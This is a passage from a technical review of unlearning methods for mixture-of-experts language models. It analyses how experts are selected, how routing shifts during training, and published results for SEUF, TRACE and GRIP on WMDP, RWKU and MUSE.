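In a second experiment, Zhuang and colleagues tested how high the affinity score needs to be. They took the top-scoring expert from each of the 26 MoE layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ranked the 26 by score, and applied unlearning to one at a time, reaching about the same RWKU score each time. MMLU stayed at 54.9% with the first-ranked expert, whose affinity score was 0.211, and was still 54.4% with an expert scoring 0.094. It fell to 42.6% with the 23rd expert, which scored 0.084, and to 23.6%, no better than guessing, with the last, which scored 0.062. An expert that plays a small part in the topic probably needs much larger changes before the model forgets anything,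 and those changes harm everything else the expert does.

However, each of the 26 experts sits in a different layer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a low score from that of an unsuitable layer. A difference of only 0.01 in affinity went with a loss of 12 points, which suggests that the layer matters. Unlearning several experts from the same layer, one at a time, would separate the two effects.

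Xie and colleagues tested their outlier rule without TRACE's other component, which reweights the retain loss. Applying gradient difference to all of Qwen1.5-MoE left MMLU at 23.0%, while applying it only to the experts above the threshold left MMLU at 57.3%. WMDP accuracy was near chance in both cases. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same restriction raised MMLU from 37.2% to 53.4%. Xie and colleagues did not compare their selection with an equal number of randomly chosen experts, so training fewer weights might account for much of the benefit.

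### What experts specialise in

A short list of experts can isolate a concept only if experts specialise in concepts or similar categories, and researchers disagree about whether they do. One view is that experts specialise in domains such as law or mathematics. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report evidence for such experts in ten models of 3.8 to 120 billion parameters.

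*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this view more limited support. It examines Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on three kinds of material: emotions in television dialogue, MMLU questions and school mathematics. Only a minority of experts were strongly specialized in one of these, and most showed little specialization. The paper scores domain experts by A(1 − H), where A is the expert's activation frequency on the domain and H is the average of −p log p over the router's weights p. The factor 1 − H is meant to measure how confidently the router selects the expert, but it is high for weights near 0 as well as near 1. With natural logarithms, −p log p is 0.078 for a weight of 0.02 and 0.095 for a weight of 0.9. The factor also never drops below 0.63, so the score depends mostly on activation frequency.

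Reducing the routing scores of these domain experts by 20% lowered the three models' performance by 0.8 to 3.3 points on mathematics and 0.3 to 2.1 points on MMLU. The experts therefore contribute to performance, but Hu, Li and colleagues report no comparison with random experts weakened by the same amount. The domains also differ in format as much as in subject, so an expert that activates more on mathematics problems may be responding to numerals.

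If experts specialise in domains, a short list of experts will cover the right subject, but editing them will also damage neighbouring knowledge. For example, removing a dangerous technique would weaken the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, the kind of loss that Li, Pan and colleagues saw in their WMDP experiments.

A second view holds that experts respond mainly to individual tokens and syntax. Herbst and colleagues trace it to studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) similarly argues that a "standing committee" of experts serves every domain, and cites earlier work in which routing matched human subject categories only weakly. On this view, the experts used most on a forget set of technical English would be those that handle technical English in general. Editing them would make the model worse at all technical English and might leave the concept in place.

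Comparison text guards against this mistake. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) looked for the experts behind single facts. They excluded any expert that ranked in the top 1% by weight on more than 5% of their questions, which removed about 5% of all experts. SEUF and TRACE have no such filter because they choose experts only from their scores on the forget set.

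Herbst and colleagues propose a third answer, that experts carry out narrow linguistic or semantic tasks. They collected the 20 passages in which an expert contributed most and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model then used the description to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.8 for most experts in the tested layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. One expert, for example, closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another completes chemical names from fragments such as "-amine".

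Herbst and colleagues then wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. One sentence ended in "the elephant in the room", where the expert should become active at "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that did most to promote the expected word. When a sentence was written for other experts, the router did not select the expert at all in 80% of cases. This is good evidence that the descriptions predict behaviour on new text. They describe the evidence as causal, but they calculated each expert's contribution without switching anything off.

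Their statistical argument is weaker. They grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the words an expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was largest with the finest clusters, which they interpret as specialisation in tasks over domains. But this divergence cannot increase when clusters merge, so finer clusters tend to give higher values anyway.

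Some of their own example experts seem to store subject knowledge. One OLMoE expert mostly processes patents and legal documents, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Experts seem to vary in how specialized they are, and a concept that someone wants removed will match a single expert only by luck. More often it will depend on several experts that are also used for other things.

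The expert may be the wrong unit to target. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that the neurons specialised in a domain are concentrated in a few experts, but that the same neurons can serve several domains. Training a whole expert to forget a concept could therefore damage neurons unrelated to it. Choosing neurons inside the listed experts would be more precise, but the search would be harder.

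### What a routing score misses

The router may often select an expert that does not store the concept, or that the model does not even need. Engmann and colleagues tested four common statistics, including activation frequency and average routing weight, on OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each layer, they took 200 token positions in Wikipedia text and used each statistic to rank the experts that the router had selected there. They switched off the highest-ranked expert, then the lowest-ranked one, and compared how much each change raised the prediction loss. If a statistic is useful, switching off the highest-ranked expert should raise the loss more.

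None of the statistics reliably predicted the damage in any of 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The average difference never reached 0.23 standard deviations. As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by their weight on that particular token. This ranking did predict the damage in the last layer of OLMoE, with a difference of 0.231.

The contrast with the control is weaker than it looks. One of the four statistics reached 0.222 in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, and Engmann and colleagues dismissed it because a second significance test gave p = 0.036. The same test gave p = 0.019 for the control, which also misses the control's corrected threshold of 0.01. The audit also used general text, so a score computed on a forget set might better predict which experts matter for that set's answers. Still, the result is enough to show that a routing score does not prove an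 expert matters.

Routing scores only measure components that the router controls. A shared expert, which GLM-4.5-Air has in each MoE layer, has an activation frequency of 1 on every text, so its frequency can't link it to a subject. Attention has no routing to record. According to Bandarkar and colleagues, MoE layers hold about 95% of the parameters in GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so experts are the sensible place to begin.

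Small forget sets add noise, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an expert's true activation frequency is 10%. If tokens were independent, a sample of 100 would usually give an estimate between 4% and 16%, and a sample of 1,000 between 8% and 12%. The real error is larger because tokens from one passage resemble each other. Zhuang and colleagues consider 100,000 tokens enough. When they compared two samples of the WMDP forget set, 87% of the top six experts in each layer matched, or about five of the six. A forget set of a few paragraphs about one person will give a much less stable list. An evaluator can estimate how unstable it is by scoring each half of the forget set separately and comparing the results.

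The probe text may also miss other ways of asking about the concept. Bandarkar and colleagues put 250 factual questions to two models in 11 English wordings each. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 125 of the questions correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others, and GLM-4.5-Air did so with 76. The experts used can also depend on the language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* compared average routing weights on Hebrew and English text and found a preference for one language in 56.2% of the experts in the Qwen base model, against about a quarter in a Nemotron model. A list based on English encyclopaedia articles could omit experts used for the same concept in a Hebrew question, so the probe text should include questions, paraphrases and translations.

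### Switching experts off

There are two common ways to switch an expert off, and they can give different results. One replaces the expert's output with zero and leaves the other weights alone, as Engmann and colleagues did. The other lowers the expert's score until the router selects the next expert instead. In the four-expert toy layer from the beginning of the report, the normal output was 5.6. Setting expert 2's output to zero gives 2.9, while lowering its score brings in expert 3 and gives 0.5. Zeroing the output measures what the expert contributes, whereas lowering the score measures how well the model performs with a substitute, which is closer to what happens when routing shifts.

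Bandarkar and colleagues used the second method in the most convincing search for single facts so far. They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B questions about obscure facts in up to 42 languages and kept the questions that a model answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. For each language, they subtracted each expert's average weight in that language. Then, for each question, they looked for experts with higher weights in the languages where the model answered correctly. They ignored the first and last few layers, which mostly handle the surface form of text. They kept at most 25 experts per question, and each had to pass a significance test and show a minimum difference in weight.

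| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air, correct answers lost | Qwen3-30B-A3B, correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The lists averaged 20 experts out of 5,760 in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 out of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The middle row matters most for removal because it shows that experts found for one question had little effect on other questions. The damage was therefore largely specific to the fact rather than a general loss of ability to answer questions.

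However, only 18% of the questions in GLM-4.5-Air and 12% in Qwen3-30B-A3B became unanswerable in every language, so the concept was rarely gone entirely. The effect was also much weaker for facts that a model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Common knowledge, which people are more likely to want removed, may therefore be harder to trace to specific experts than these figures suggest.

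An expert whose removal ruins an answer may store the fact or may only perform a step in retrieving it, as Bandarkar and colleagues note. In languages where the model failed, they also tried raising the scores of the experts they had found, but this did not help. The experts probably depended on information from earlier layers that was missing in those languages.

Redundancy can produce the opposite error, in which a relevant expert appears not to matter. Switching experts off turned 3% to 4% of wrong answers into correct ones, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that a model can reach an answer by another route. Presumably a model also does this when its answer stays correct, but then the answer doesn't show it. Tests should therefore switch experts off in groups as well as singly, and always compare the results with those from switching off random groups of the same size.

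Averages can also hide large effects on a few tokens. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts from single layers of OLMoE. In the five early and middle layers they tested, the average loss rose by at most 0.083, equivalent to an 8% fall in the probability of the correct token. But in one of those layers, the loss rose by at least 0.709 for one token in twenty, enough to halve that probability. In the last layer, the probability fell by more than 90% for the worst-affected twentieth of tokens. A fact often depends on one or two tokens, such as a name or a date, so a causal check should measure the loss on those tokens rather than the average over whole passages.

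A gentler test perturbs the router and leaves every expert in place. Hu, Li and colleagues added a perturbation of size 1 to the routing scores and measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They call the experts with the largest effects driver experts, and found the strongest effects in the middle layers. Reducing the routing scores of these experts by 20% lowered mathematics results by 4.9 to 8.8 points but MMLU results by at most 1.0. An expert can therefore strongly influence calculation but have little effect on factual questions, so the test has to use questions about the concept itself.

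Perturbing the router cannot show what an unused expert holds if the perturbation is smaller than the expert's selection margin. In the toy layer, expert 4's score is 2.0 below the level it needs for selection, so raising it by 1 changes nothing, whatever the expert would have returned. Switching off an expert that the router never selects also changes nothing, so the evaluator has to make the router select the expert to find out what it holds.

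## How ordinary unlearning changes the routing

Training can lower an ordinary unlearning loss by either changing an expert or bypassing it, so the experts that hold the knowledge can remain largely intact. The router then sends the text to other experts, which never held the knowledge, and training changes those instead.

### How training displaces an expert

A selected expert affects a layer through its output and through the weight that the router gives it. Unlearning can change either. If the softmax covers only the selected experts, a small change in expert j's score affects the layer's output y at the rate

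$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = w_j\,\big(f_j(x) - y\big)$$

where w_j is the expert's weight and f_j(x) its output. In the toy layer from the beginning of the report, expert 2 has a weight of 0.27 and returns 10, while the layer returns 5.6. The rate is therefore about 1.2, and lowering expert 2's score lowers the layer's output.

Suppose the model answers a forget-set question correctly only while this output stays near 5.6, so gradient ascent pushes the output down. Training can then go as follows.

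1. Each step slightly lowers both expert 2's output and its score.
2. The score slips from 1.0 towards 0.9, which is expert 3's score. This alone takes the layer's output only from 5.6 to 5.5.
3. The score drops below 0.9, the router selects expert 3 instead, and the output falls to 0.5. The model now gets the question wrong.
4. Expert 2 no longer receives the token or any gradient from it, so whatever training had not yet overwritten stays in its weights.
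5. Expert 3 receives the token and the forget gradient. Training changes its weights, although they never held the answer, and the model gets worse at other text that uses expert 3.
6. Expert 3's score may fall in turn, which brings in yet another expert.

To reach 0.5 by changing expert 2's output alone, training would have to move it from 10 to about −9, whereas the change in routing needed a shift of only 0.1 in one score. But the gradient does not direct training towards the swap, because it contains no information about what an unselected expert would return. The swap could just as well have raised the output. Such a swap probably helps unlearning more often than not because an expert that has not learned to process a token tends to predict badly, and gradient ascent does not reverse a change that makes predictions worse.

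Zhu and colleagues also argue that the router is the easier target, since one small matrix controls access to every expert in a layer. They report larger gradients for the router than for the experts but give no figures, and because they trained with AdamW, a larger gradient doesn't necessarily mean a larger change. Their learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a router row in their larger model has 2,048 weights. If hidden-state values are about 1 in size and every weight moves in the direction that lowers the expert's score, one step lowers it by about 0.06. Two such steps would close a margin of 0.1. Real steps are less well aligned, but a run of thousands of steps leaves plenty of time to displace experts with narrow margins.

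### Four methods on sparse and dense models

Zhuang and colleagues first described this problem in a pilot study. They applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU to two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and to two dense models, LLaMA3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They tuned each combination of model and method on WMDP and compared the best results. The MoE models mostly forgot less than the dense ones and lost more general ability. The table gives the scores as percentages, with forget accuracy measured on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

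| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, forget accuracy | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, forget accuracy | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Gradient difference | 29.6 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 39.3 |
| NPO | 34.5 | 46.1 | 32.0 | 47.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |

On Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU came closest to chance on the forget set, but the model's MMLU score fell by 24 points. NPO did the least damage but removed the least knowledge. Xie and colleagues later ran the first three methods on the same Qwen model and on the chat version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and MMLU scores ended between 23.0% and 37.2%. Their NPO run on Qwen scored 24.8%, far below the 46.1% in the table, so results depend heavily on the settings and on when training stops.

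The damage to MoE models is therefore well supported. The comparison with dense models is weaker evidence that routing causes the damage, because the four models also differ in size, training data and developer. Zhuang and colleagues also had to change the RMU settings for the MoE models, because RMU removed nothing from either one with the original settings.

They then ran the forget set through the model at successive stages of gradient ascent and compared the selected experts with those the original model selected. The average overlap across all layers fell steadily as training improved the forget loss. They concluded that the routers had moved from experts that held the knowledge to experts that did not, which they call a shortcut. But both measures change as training proceeds, so their changing together does not show that one caused the other. They also did not test what knowledge the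 newly selected experts held.

Some of the shift might occur in any training run. *AME-TS* found large routing changes during ordinary fine-tuning of a forecasting model, and *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tracks the share of unshifted routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B as a sign of training stability. The pilot study has no control for this, so it does not show how much of the shift is specific to unlearning. A useful control would train the original model on harmless text for the same number of steps and measure the overlap again.

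### Training the routers alone

One part of the pilot compares gradient ascent on routers and experts together, on routers alone, and on experts alone. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures, as explained below. All scores are percentages.

| Model and weights trained | Forget accuracy | MMLU | Forget accuracy expected from general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, before unlearning | 41.9 | 59.8 | – |
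| Qwen1.5-MoE, routers and experts | 29.5 | 33.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, routers only | 25.3 | 29.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, experts only | 25.4 | 32.4 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, before unlearning | 38.0 | 55.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, routers and experts | 24.6 | 31.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, routers only | 23.8 | 33.2 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, experts only | 26.0 | 34.4 | 29.1 |

Training only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE lowered forget accuracy from 41.9% to 25.3%, which is practically chance. The expert weights did not change, so putting the original routers back would restore the original model exactly. Forget accuracy can therefore fall to chance without any knowledge being erased.

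It is less clear that the routers had learned to steer hazardous questions away from the right experts. MMLU accuracy fell from 59.8% to 29.8% in the same run, about five points above guessing. A model that can no longer answer questions about history or law will also fail at questions about hacking, even if training didn't single out that topic.

The last column estimates how much of the forgetting such general damage would explain. After router-only training, Qwen1.5-MoE kept 14% of its MMLU advantage over guessing. If it had kept the same share of its advantage on the forget set, its forget accuracy would have been 27.3%. The actual score was two points lower. Across the six runs, general damage would account for at least two thirds of the drop, and for all of it when Qwen's routers and experts were trained together. The estimate makes the crude assumption that damage spreads evenly over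 subjects, but it still suggests that most of the forgetting came from general damage to the models.

Gradient ascent is also the method most likely to cause such a collapse, since it has no retain loss. Zhuang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with a method that has one. A router trained under a retain loss might redirect only the forget set and leave MMLU scores largely intact. The shortcut would then be harder for an evaluator to detect, because there would be no large drop in MMLU scores to reveal it.

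Training only the routers left the experts unchanged, yet MMLU fell about as far as in the other runs. Selecting unsuitable experts must therefore be enough to do serious damage. This also counts against part of the paper's explanation, which attributes the loss of general ability mainly to forgetting imposed on experts that never held the knowledge.

An experiment without unlearning supports this. In *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the routing scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and left all its weights unchanged. More noise made the selected experts overlap less with the original ones and changed the model's next-token predictions. It also made the answers more varied, as raising the sampling temperature (the usual setting for randomness) does. At similar levels of variety, however, noisy routing often gave less accurate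 answers than a higher temperature.

### Routing stability and what it measures

Zhu and colleagues put a number on the shift. Their routing stability is the Jaccard similarity between the experts selected before and after unlearning, which divides the number of experts in both sets by the number in either:

$$RS = \frac{|S_{\text{pre}} \cap S_{\text{post}}|}{|S_{\text{pre}} \cup S_{\text{post}}|}$$

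They average this over inputs and layers. It is easy to misread as the share of experts kept. If the router selects k experts each time and m of them stay the same, the two sets together contain 2k − m experts, so

$$RS = \frac{m}{2k-m}, \qquad m = \frac{2k\,RS}{1+RS}$$

If 4 of the 8 selected experts stay the same, the stability is 0.33. A stability of 0.5 means that more than 5 stayed the same. Two random sets of 8 from 128 experts would share half an expert on average, for a stability of about 0.03.

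The next table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Retain accuracy is the MMLU score, which was about 70% before unlearning. The KL method is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

| Method | Routing stability | Experts kept, of 8 | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.21 | 2.8 | 26 | 32 |
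| KL | 0.42 | 4.7 | 28 | 35 |
| RMU | 0.43 | 4.8 | 26 | 35 |
| NPO | 0.45 | 5.0 | 33 | 48 |

Under gradient difference, stability averaged 0.21, which means the router kept about three of eight experts. This conversion is approximate, because the same average could also mean that a fifth of the inputs kept all their experts and the rest kept none. Stability ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 on the news corpus of MUSE, so the shift is not limited to hazardous topics.

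Routing stability is only loosely related to retain accuracy. Routing was twice as stable under RMU as under gradient difference, but retain accuracy was only three points higher. Retain accuracy also depends on how much the experts themselves change. In two other runs, Zhu and colleagues used a penalty to keep the routing fairly steady, and stability was 0.89 and 0.88. Retain accuracy was 58% when training could change only one expert and 47% when it could change all of them.

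The two papers also measured different things. Zhuang and colleagues tracked overlap on the forget set, which shows whether text on the unwanted topic still reaches its original experts. If overlap is low, the knowledge may survive in experts that training no longer reaches. Zhu and colleagues define routing stability on the retain set. Low stability means that unrelated text now goes to different experts, which helps explain a loss of general ability but is not direct evidence that the model bypasses the experts holding the unwanted knowledge.

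An unlearned model could have a perfect retain-set stability score of 1 while sending every forget-set token to new experts. This shortcut would bypass the knowledge without disturbing anything else. Zhu and colleagues reply that the same router rows serve both sets, so keeping routing stable on retained text limits how much it can change on the forget set. This is plausible mainly where the two kinds of text are similar. An evaluator should compute the routing overlap between the original and unlearned models on both sets, which takes only a forward pass through each model. A low overlap on the forget set would show that the model now uses other experts, but not whether the old ones still hold the answers.

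### Why freezing the router is not enough

Zhu and colleagues froze the router's weights while unlearning with RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, to prevent training from using the router as a shortcut. Stability rose only from 0.43 to 0.57, or from about 4.8 experts kept to 5.8. Forget accuracy was 26% with or without the freeze, and retain accuracy fell slightly, from 35% to 32%.

A frozen router can still select different experts because training changes the hidden states that reach it, as happened in the toy layer when the token's hidden state changed slightly. In a deep model, each changed selection alters the input to the next layer, which can change the selection there too. If only experts are trained, only the first MoE layer's routing is guaranteed to stay the same, because no trained weights come before its router.

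With the router frozen, the model still replaced 2.2 of 8 experts, compared with 3.2 without freezing, so about two thirds of the shift remained. This weakens the idea that the shortcut depends mainly on changes to router weights. Drifting hidden states may account for a different share of the shift in a normal run, because freezing the router confines all the unlearning to the experts and probably makes the hidden states drift more.

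RMU may also be an unfavourable case for freezing the router, because it deliberately changes the hidden states that later routers receive. Its loss depends on the hidden state at one chosen layer and sends no gradient to routers beyond it, so any change in routing after that layer must come from the hidden states. A frozen router might work better with a method that changes them less. But when Zhuang and colleagues trained only the experts, using gradient ascent, MMLU was also below 35% in both models. They also observed that the routing shift persisted with fixed routers.

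### Experts with too little retain data

Xie and colleagues give a different diagnosis. The retain loss is supposed to stop unlearning from damaging general ability, but it reaches an expert only through retain-set tokens that the router sends there. Under gradient difference, their formula for an expert's gradient therefore has a forget part and a retain part:

$$\nabla_{\theta_j} L = -p_j^f\,\bar g_j^f + \lambda\, p_j^r\,\bar g_j^r$$

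When forget-set inputs activate an expert often and retain-set inputs rarely do, unlearning puts strong pressure on that expert to change, and the retain loss does little to correct it. The paper calls this a forget-retain routing mismatch.

A larger λ does not solve the problem, because a value that suits one expert may not suit another. Suppose expert A processes 30% of forget-set tokens and 2% of retain-set tokens, while expert B processes 5% and 10%. If the average gradients are equally large and λ is 1, the forget part of the gradient is 15 times as large as the retain part for A and half as large for B. Raising λ to 15 balances the two parts for A, but makes B's retain part 30 times as large as its forget part, so B can hardly forget anything.

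Gradient difference normally used general Wikipedia text as its retain data. When they replaced that text with curated biology and cybersecurity text, the retain data was routed more like the forget set in the last four MoE layers, and the trade-off between forgetting and MMLU performance improved. The result was comparable to that of TRACE, which keeps the Wikipedia text but gives extra weight to tokens that reach the neglected experts. The curated text also differs in content, however, so its routing may not be the only reason it helped.

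A breakdown of TRACE suggests that the mismatch explains a fairly small part of the damage on WMDP. Confining training to the experts that the forget set uses most already prevented most of the MMLU loss. Giving extra weight to some retain tokens added only 0.9 points on Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.1 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The extra weight helped more on the MUSE books corpus, raising the score for retained knowledge from 55.2 to 66.0. But the original model scored 62.5 and had not trained on that retain set, so the model was partly learning new material.

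Zhuang and colleagues locate the damage in experts that process the forget set only after the routing shifts, whereas Xie and colleagues locate it in the experts that the forget set used from the start. The two processes could also reinforce each other. When a new expert starts receiving forget-set tokens, its forget frequency jumps while its retain frequency may stay low, so the mismatch moves to that expert. Large changes to poorly protected experts, in turn, alter the hidden states and shift the routing in later layers.

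An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that routing forget-set text to the wrong experts is not the main cause of the damage. They constrained router updates to preserve the routing of the forget set but not that of the retain set. This should have prevented much of the damage if misrouted forget-set text were the main cause, but retain accuracy rose only from 35% to 41%, compared with about 70% before unlearning. However, they did not report the routing overlap on the forget set, and drifting hidden states may have changed its routing despite the constraint.

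A direct test would restore the original weights of one group of experts at a time in a damaged model. If MMLU recovered after restoring the experts that had taken over the forget set, the damage would lie in those experts. If it recovered after restoring the experts that the forget set used originally, weak protection by the retain loss would be the better explanation. If it recovered only once the original routing was also restored, the main problem would be the selection of unsuitable experts, as in the router-only runs. None of the three papers reports such a test.

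## Choosing an unlearning method for a sparse model

Anyone removing a topic from an MoE model has to decide which experts to train, how much the router may change, and how to weight the retain data. Three published methods make these choices differently. Each works on top of an ordinary unlearning loss such as gradient difference or NPO.

| Method | Experts trained | Router | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
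| SEUF | The one with the highest affinity score | Trained in that expert's layer, with an extra loss that favours the expert | Whatever the base method uses |
| GRIP | All | Trained, within limits that protect retain-set selections | Whatever the base method uses |
| TRACE | Those that the forget set uses unusually often | Frozen | Extra weight on tokens that reach the trained experts |

### Which experts to train

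SEUF freezes everything except the expert with the highest affinity score and the router in its layer, then runs the chosen unlearning method. In Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this trains 0.06% of the parameters.

Zhuang and colleagues combined SEUF with four base methods. The table shows their results for Qwen1.5-MoE on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, as percentages. Before unlearning, the model scored 41.9% on these questions and 59.8% on MMLU.

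| Base method with SEUF | Forget accuracy | MMLU | MMLU gain over training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.9 | 50.1 | 16.2 |
| Gradient difference | 24.5 | 53.0 | 23.3 |
| NPO | 32.0 | 54.7 | 8.6 |
| RMU | 25.4 | 53.5 | 17.9 |

Adding SEUF improved MMLU in every case, though NPO still left about 40% of the removable knowledge in place. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the gains ranged from 0.9 points with NPO to 19.6 with gradient ascent. Some of these gains came with less forgetting. RMU ended at 28.6% forget accuracy with SEUF and 25.3% without it. The training settings also differed. SEUF used twice the learning rate of most base methods and batches of 16 instead of 4.

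Zhuang and colleagues then trained more experts, choosing them either from one layer or from the whole model. They used gradient ascent throughout and aimed for equal forgetting. The table gives MMLU scores as percentages.

| Experts trained | DeepSeek-V2-Lite on WMDP, same layer | DeepSeek-V2-Lite on WMDP, different layers | Qwen1.5-MoE on RWKU, same layer | Qwen1.5-MoE on RWKU, different layers |
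|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| 3 | – | 28.5 | 37.0 | 42.2 |
| 6 | 46.5 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 38.7 |
| 1, plus 4 shared experts | 35.5 | – | 24.5 | – |

Updating only one expert gave the best score in both models. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that updates to experts in the same layer partly cancel out, while updates in different layers disrupt the model at several levels. The DeepSeek-V2-Lite results fit this explanation, but in Qwen1.5-MoE, spreading the updated experts over several layers did less damage than keeping them in one layer.

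Training the shared experts as well lowered DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score by 15 points and Qwen1.5-MoE's to chance level. This is unsurprising, since every token passes through the shared experts. A developer who suspects that they hold part of the concept therefore has no tested way to remove it.

Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the rule that one expert is best. Zhuang and colleagues also tried unlearning with ESFT's selection method, which picks experts in every layer and trained 2.9% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's parameters. With gradient ascent on WMDP, ESFT reached 27.4% forget accuracy and 51.1% on MMLU, while SEUF reached 27.0% and 51.0%. On the larger Mixtral-8×7B, forgetting was also nearly equal, and the MMLU scores were 63.9% for ESFT and 63.6% for SEUF. On WMDP, SEUF was clearly better only on Qwen1.5-MoE. On RWKU, it also did better on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, scoring 54.9% on MMLU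 compared with 50.0% for ESFT. But ESFT trained many experts across all layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and lost only about five points on MMLU, so the collapse with six experts probably has some other cause, such as the learning rate or the stopping point.

Xie and colleagues compared several ways of choosing experts, including their own outlier rule. In the next table, forget accuracy is the average over WMDP's cybersecurity and biosecurity questions, and all scores are percentages.

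| Experts trained | Qwen1.5-MoE, forget accuracy | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, forget accuracy | DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.9 | 59.5 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| One (SEUF) | 26.1 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 45.5 |
| Top experts in each layer (ESFT) | 28.3 | 53.2 | 24.9 | 51.0 |
| Outlier experts | 26.6 | 57.3 | 24.9 | 53.4 |
| Outlier experts, reweighted retain loss (TRACE) | 27.1 | 58.2 | 26.4 | 55.4 |

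Here, training several experts worked better than training one. Xie and colleagues argue that training a single expert limits unlearning too much when many experts hold the knowledge, so SEUF needs more steps or a higher learning rate, which harms the model. But their settings may exaggerate the difference. They ran SEUF at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and called this its original learning rate, whereas Zhuang and colleagues give 1 × 10⁻⁴.

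SEUF looks strongest on RWKU, where the forget set describes 100 famous people. With gradient ascent, the RWKU score fell to 0.006 on Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.000 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while MMLU fell by only 2.7 and 0.6 points. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 1,664 routed experts, and the one that SEUF trained is unlikely to have held nearly everything the model knew about 100 people. More likely, training made that expert disrupt answers about people. The facts may then remain in other experts, so a score of zero after training one expert is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

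For a broad topic, training several experts that the forget set uses heavily seems the better default. The evidence comes from one comparison on two fairly small models, so SEUF is also worth running, since it takes little compute.

### What to do with the router

SEUF adds a term called the router anchor loss, which is meant to keep the chosen expert active during unlearning. In the target expert's layer it is

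$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_i (g_i - a_i)^2$$

where g_i is the router's weight for expert i, and a_i is 1 for the target expert and 0 for the others. The method multiplies this loss by a constant α and adds it to the forget and retain losses.

In the toy layer from the beginning of the report, a softmax over all four experts gives expert 1 a weight of 0.57 and expert 2 a weight of 0.21. If expert 2 is the target, the anchor loss is (0.21 − 1)² + 0.57², or about 0.95. The loss reaches zero only when expert 2 has all the weight, so it pushes the router to use the target more than it did before unlearning, beyond just keeping the selection stable.

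The anchor loss seems to matter little. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with gradient ascent on RWKU, MMLU was 54.4% without the anchor loss, 54.9% with α = 1 and 54.7% with α = 1,000. The forget score was zero in all three cases. These differences of at most half a point come from single runs and could be chance, so SEUF's advantage seems to come almost entirely from training so few weights.

Zhu and colleagues describe SEUF's penalty as acting on the router's weights, but Zhuang and colleagues define it on the router's outputs. A penalty on the weights keeps the router matrix near its original values but does not limit drift in the hidden states that reach it, which can also change the routing. A penalty on the outputs responds to routing changes from either cause. If Zhu and colleagues implemented the version they describe, the results they report for SEUF are from a different method.

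#### GRIP's two rules

GRIP replaces the penalty with hard limits. A penalty increases the loss when routing changes, but training can still change the routing if the forget loss falls enough to offset the increase. GRIP blocks router updates that would change which experts process a retain-set token, but lets expert weights change freely.

Let u be a proposed change to expert j's row in the router matrix, and x the hidden state of a retain-set token. The change in expert j's score on that token is the product u · x, and GRIP requires

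$$u \cdot x = 0 \;\text{ if the router selected } j, \qquad u \cdot x \le \tau - \varepsilon \;\text{ if it did not}$$

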